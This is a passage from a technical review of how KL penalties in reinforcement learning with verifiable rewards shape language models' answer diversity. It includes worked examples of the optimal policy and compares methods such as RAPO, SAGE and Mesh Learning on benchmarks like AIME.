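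On eight-digit numbers, the learner with the weighted penalty did significantly better than one with the ordinary penalty. It raised the probability of the right choice at critical tokens and kept it high, whereas with the ordinary penalty that probability often returned to its starting value. Vassoyan and colleagues published these results only as learning curves. In another test with nine seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 gave slightly better results than the ordinary penalty, with wide error margins. Performance dropped sharply at an exponent of 10,000, where even a J of 0.9995 leaves less than 1% of the penalty.

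The ordinary penalty in this comparison was very strong. Its coefficient was 5, so a correct answer's reward of 1 offset only 0.2 nats of divergence. With this penalty, even the exact optimum would raise a 49% success rate to only 54%. The researchers varied the exponent but not the coefficient, so a weaker ordinary penalty might have worked as well. The weighting also can't help where the reference is confidently wrong, as they acknowledge.

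### The odds that a penalty preserves

The first section's formula for the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. An answer with a reference probability of zero therefore stays at zero, and answers with equal rewards keep the same relative odds they had under the reference.

Suppose a question has two correct answers. The reference gives answer A 10% of the time, answer B 0.1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.

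| Penalty coefficient β | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answers | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0 nats |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.23% | 76.6% | 0.07 nats |
| 1/3 | 68.6% | 0.69% | 30.7% | 1.0 nats |
| 1/10 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.04% | 2.3 nats |

A remains 100 times as likely as B at every β. But B becomes almost ten times as likely as it was under the reference, so the chance of seeing it at least once in 64 attempts rises from 6% to 47%. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the exact optimum never makes a correct answer less likely than it was under the reference. If training makes some correct answers harder to find, it either failed to reach that optimum or had no penalty.

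Now suppose only B is correct. At a β of one third, the best policy gives B just 2% of the time, so the penalty holds the learner back. At DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, making B certain takes 6.9 nats, which reduces the reward by only 0.007. The weak penalties common in reasoning models rule out almost nothing that the reference can write.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every option with nonzero probability under the reference keeps nonzero probability at the optimum, and concludes that KL regularization prevents collapse onto a few options. This conclusion is true only in a narrow sense, because a nonzero probability can be far too small to matter.

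### What a finite sample misses

A learner can reward only the answers it samples. Under the reference, B appears in about 6% of groups of 64 answers. An answer with a probability of one in a million would appear in about one group in 16,000. Every group that contains A but not B makes A more likely and everything else, including B, less likely, so B may be rarer by the time A dominates than it was at the start.

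The penalty does little to prevent this. A policy that gives both correct answers in their original proportions has a KL divergence of 2.293 nats from the reference, and one that always gives A has a divergence of 2.303. With β at 0.001, dropping B therefore lowers the penalised reward by 0.00001. Dropping correct answers that made up half of the reference's successes would lower it by only 0.0007. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes poorer performance under standard KL penalties to this mode-seeking tendency.

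A stronger penalty preserves more variety, but how much it hurts performance depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) varied the penalty coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model and compared the results with those from replaying correct answers found earlier in training. On a task called PantryPlan, where the original model already gave varied answers, training with a β of 0.3 produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts 82.5% of the time, compared with 79.7% for replay. On a mathematics task, the rate was 20.7% with a β of 0.3 and 81.6% with replay.

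### Correct answers as a target

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines rewards that can only be 0 or 1. If a question has two correct answers, A and B, a policy earns the maximum reward by always giving A, always giving B or mixing the two, so the reward alone provides no reason to keep both. Of all the policies that are always correct, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference is the reference with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. Its divergence from the reference is −ln A₁, where A₁ is the reference's success rate. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy approaches the filtered model as β falls towards zero.

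For binary rewards, the success rate μ at the optimum also determines β:

1/β = ln [μ/(1 − μ)] + ln [(1 − A₁)/A₁]

Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate μ instead of β, because μ means the same thing for every reference. The table shows the formulas' results for a target of 90%.

| Reference success rate | β for 90% success | Divergence at 90% | Divergence at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
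| 0.1% | 0.11 | 5.9 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.8 nats | 2.3 nats |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.4 nats | 0.7 nats |

A real training set mixes questions of all three kinds. With a single β of 0.23, the best success rates would be about 7%, 90% and 99%, so the penalty restricts learning most on the questions the reference rarely solves.

Dymetman shows that a learner π cannot be trained towards the filtered model p* by minimising KL(π‖p*), the divergence in its usual order. It is infinite if the learner gives any probability to a wrong answer, and language models practically always do. The reverse divergence, KL(p*‖π), is finite and can serve as a training objective. Dymetman's result concerns p* as a direct target, and an ordinary penalty towards the original reference still has an optimum that approaches p*.

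A network may be unable to represent p*. Dymetman's example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The learner chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't check the first token when it writes the third. The simplest way to succeed is to repeat one token throughout. At a β of 0.2, the three sequences that do this had 97% of the probability, and at 0.1 a single sequence had 97%. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the six valid sequences whose middle token is different.

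The policy that minimised KL(p*‖π) stayed much closer to the filtered model, but only 39% of its sequences were valid, compared with 35% for the reference. For a learner this limited, avoiding collapse meant giving up almost all of the improvement in validity.

Collapse also occurred when the learner could represent p*, because steep early gains in reward led it towards a single sequence. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced this problem, which is a reason to lower β gradually.

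*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty that compares the learner's distribution with the reference's only over correct answers, so raising the success rate does not by itself increase the penalty. In a controlled test with five seeds, the learner kept more kinds of correct answer under this penalty than under others, at similar accuracy.

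### Reversing the divergence

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* that the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), confines learners to what their reference already does. Their method, RAPO, penalises KL(π_ref‖π) instead and adds an entropy bonus. This penalty stays finite when the learner writes something that the reference never would, so the optimal policy can include such answers.

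Reversing the order of the two policies in the KL divergence does not by itself make answer B more likely relative to answer A. The optimum for the reversed penalty, given in the section on estimators, also multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, so A would still be 100 times as likely as B. An entropy bonus narrows this gap with either order. With the usual order and equal weights on the bonus and the penalty, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1, but answers with zero probability under the reference stay at zero.

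RAPO also flattens the reference policy where the learner fails. It raises the reference probabilities to a power φ(r) between 0 and 1, then rescales them. One version uses a power of 0.5 for wrong answers and 0.88 for correct ones. At a power of 0.5, a token that was 100 times as likely as another becomes 10 times as likely.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and measured pass@1024, the chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. The table gives results for the larger model on two years of the AIME competition. The last two columns cover only questions that the original model failed to solve in 2,048 attempts.

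| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Unsolved, 2024 | Unsolved, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 64.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 74.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| RAPO without reweighting | 68.8% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| RAPO | 80.9% | 71.4% | 35.0% | 47.9% |

RAPO's full version beat GRPO on every test with this model, but with the smaller model it scored slightly below the original model on AIME 2024. Each "unsolved" group contains at most about ten questions. The zeros also exaggerate the original model's limits. If its true chance of solving a question is one in 2,048, it has a 37% chance of failing 2,048 times in a row, but a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 new attempts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that RAPO's advantage shrinks when only a few attempts are allowed.

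The comparison may not isolate the effect of the order of the policies in the divergence. The baseline follows DeepSeek's GRPO, whose k3 loss term already has the gradient of the reversed divergence at each token. RAPO uses another estimator, whose gradient is almost zero for tokens that are rare under the reference. If the learner makes a token 1,000 times as likely as the reference does, the multiplier in the gradient is 0.007, compared with about 1 for k3. RAPO may explore more because its penalty is weak on unusual text.

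### Reshaping the reference

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, keep the usual order and change the reference. They multiply it by a guide function q, so that the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ q(y) π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

If q were 100 times as large for B as for A, the two answers would be equally likely. But nobody knows in advance which rare answers are correct, so Lee and colleagues base q on the learner's uncertainty. In their best version, q is above 1 for tokens the learner writes where its entropy exceeds a threshold. The learner in effect earns a small bonus at points with several plausible continuations, whether or not it reaches a correct answer.

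They motivate this with an earlier theorem that ordinary training cannot give a noticeable probability to a correct answer whose probability under the reference was negligible. The theorem assumes that such answers are too rare to appear among the learner's samples. It would not hold at the exact optimum, because B can rise there from 0.1% to 0.99% and so cross a threshold of 0.5%.

The table gives averages over three mathematics tests and five seeds for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

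| Training | One attempt (pass@1) | 256 attempts (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with the usual KL penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO with no penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with the reversed penalty | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Removing the penalty raised the reward in training but lowered both test scores, so the penalty also helped. SAGE had the best averages, though its lead over the reversed penalty at 256 attempts was negligible. On a model that had already learned long reasoning, GRPO reduced pass@64 from 77.8% to 77.1%, and SAGE recovered less than half of the loss. Proofs by contradiction, identified by keywords, appeared in 3.3% of SAGE's correct AIME solutions and 0.8% of GRPO's, which suggests that SAGE revives some rare approaches.

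### Keeping several strategies alive

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studies runs in which accuracy improves and then suddenly collapses. It defines a strategy as a group of answers whose probabilities training tends to raise or lower together, and finds that these groups roughly match different solution methods. Huang, Xu and Li argue that training concentrates probability on one strategy until the model has too few strategies left to solve varied problems.

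They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't always prevent this. If the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy uses that strategy almost exclusively. For example, if one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the gap multiplies the odds in favour of the better strategy by 2.7 at a β of 0.1, and by e^100 at a β of 0.001.

The proof treats each method as a single option with a fixed average reward. A policy that could choose among complete answers would keep the correct ones from both methods, and even at a tiny β the odds between the methods would shift by a factor of only 9/8. The theorem therefore applies to a learner that can choose a method but can't separate that method's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

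The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, has a stronger model suggest four solution methods for each training question. The learner tries all four, and a regularizer compares how much the probability of each method's correct answers has risen relative to the original model, then favours the methods that have gained least. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B averaged 43.3% with GRPO, with or without a KL penalty, and 56.7% with Mesh Learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 9.2% and 13.3%. Mesh Learning's lead was larger when the models had 128 attempts.

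Adding the suggested methods to GRPO without the regularizer left Qwen3-4B at 43.3%, so the suggestions alone do not explain the gain. But the stronger model had already found those methods, so the experiment is better evidence about preserving rare strategies than about discovering them.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. Its method divides each reward by the outcome's probability, so rare correct answers receive larger rewards. At the optimum, each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward, which would make A and B equally likely.

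### Does the reward add abilities?

These results are part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening. Its usual sign is that the model solves more problems when given one attempt at each, but the same number or fewer when given many attempts.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this pattern in a run on Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the original model could solve and gained 5.4% new ones. The net loss is small, but the new problems show that training did more than narrow an existing set. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) argue that RLVR sharpened a 1-billion-parameter model, partly because the model's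 internal signals of reasoning mistakes barely changed. Yet the model did not lose breadth, since its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

The choice of training problems seems to matter. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of breadth to continued training on problems that the model already solves. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's. The trained model also solved some problems that the original had failed 256 times, although that finding has the same selection problem as RAPO's "unsolved" questions.

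The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when reinforcement learning followed supervised training on worked solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretrained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested sharpening by rewarding a model for writing answers that were likely under its original policy, whether or not they were correct. On the MATH-500 test, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 58.3% to 63.5% and then collapsed to 19.6%, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, which makes the most likely answers short. Rewarding correct answers gave a stable 66.9%, and beam search, which looks for likely answers without training, reached 69.2%. But on harder competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter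 model, rewarding correctness beat every form of sharpening and also improved success over many attempts.

This is good evidence against the idea that training only makes likely answers likelier. If A were wrong and B correct, a reward for correctness would favour B, even though sharpening would favour A. The KL-penalised optimum would also favour B, but it only reweights the reference, so this evidence doesn't show that training creates answers the reference could never write. Mittal and colleagues found that weaker penalties generally worked better, as expected when correct answers are rare.

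Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from a small number of tokens, as in the addition experiment. Training had raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token at the positions where the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the total. This raised the original model's score to 18.4%. Forcing it to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised its score to 13.2%.

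The combination has to run both models at every token, but over 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. Much of the trained model's loss of variety therefore came from changes that contributed little to its accuracy. A penalty like the one Vassoyan and colleagues used, which is weak at the few decisive tokens and strong elsewhere, might prevent some of those changes, provided the reference is uncertain at the decisive tokens.
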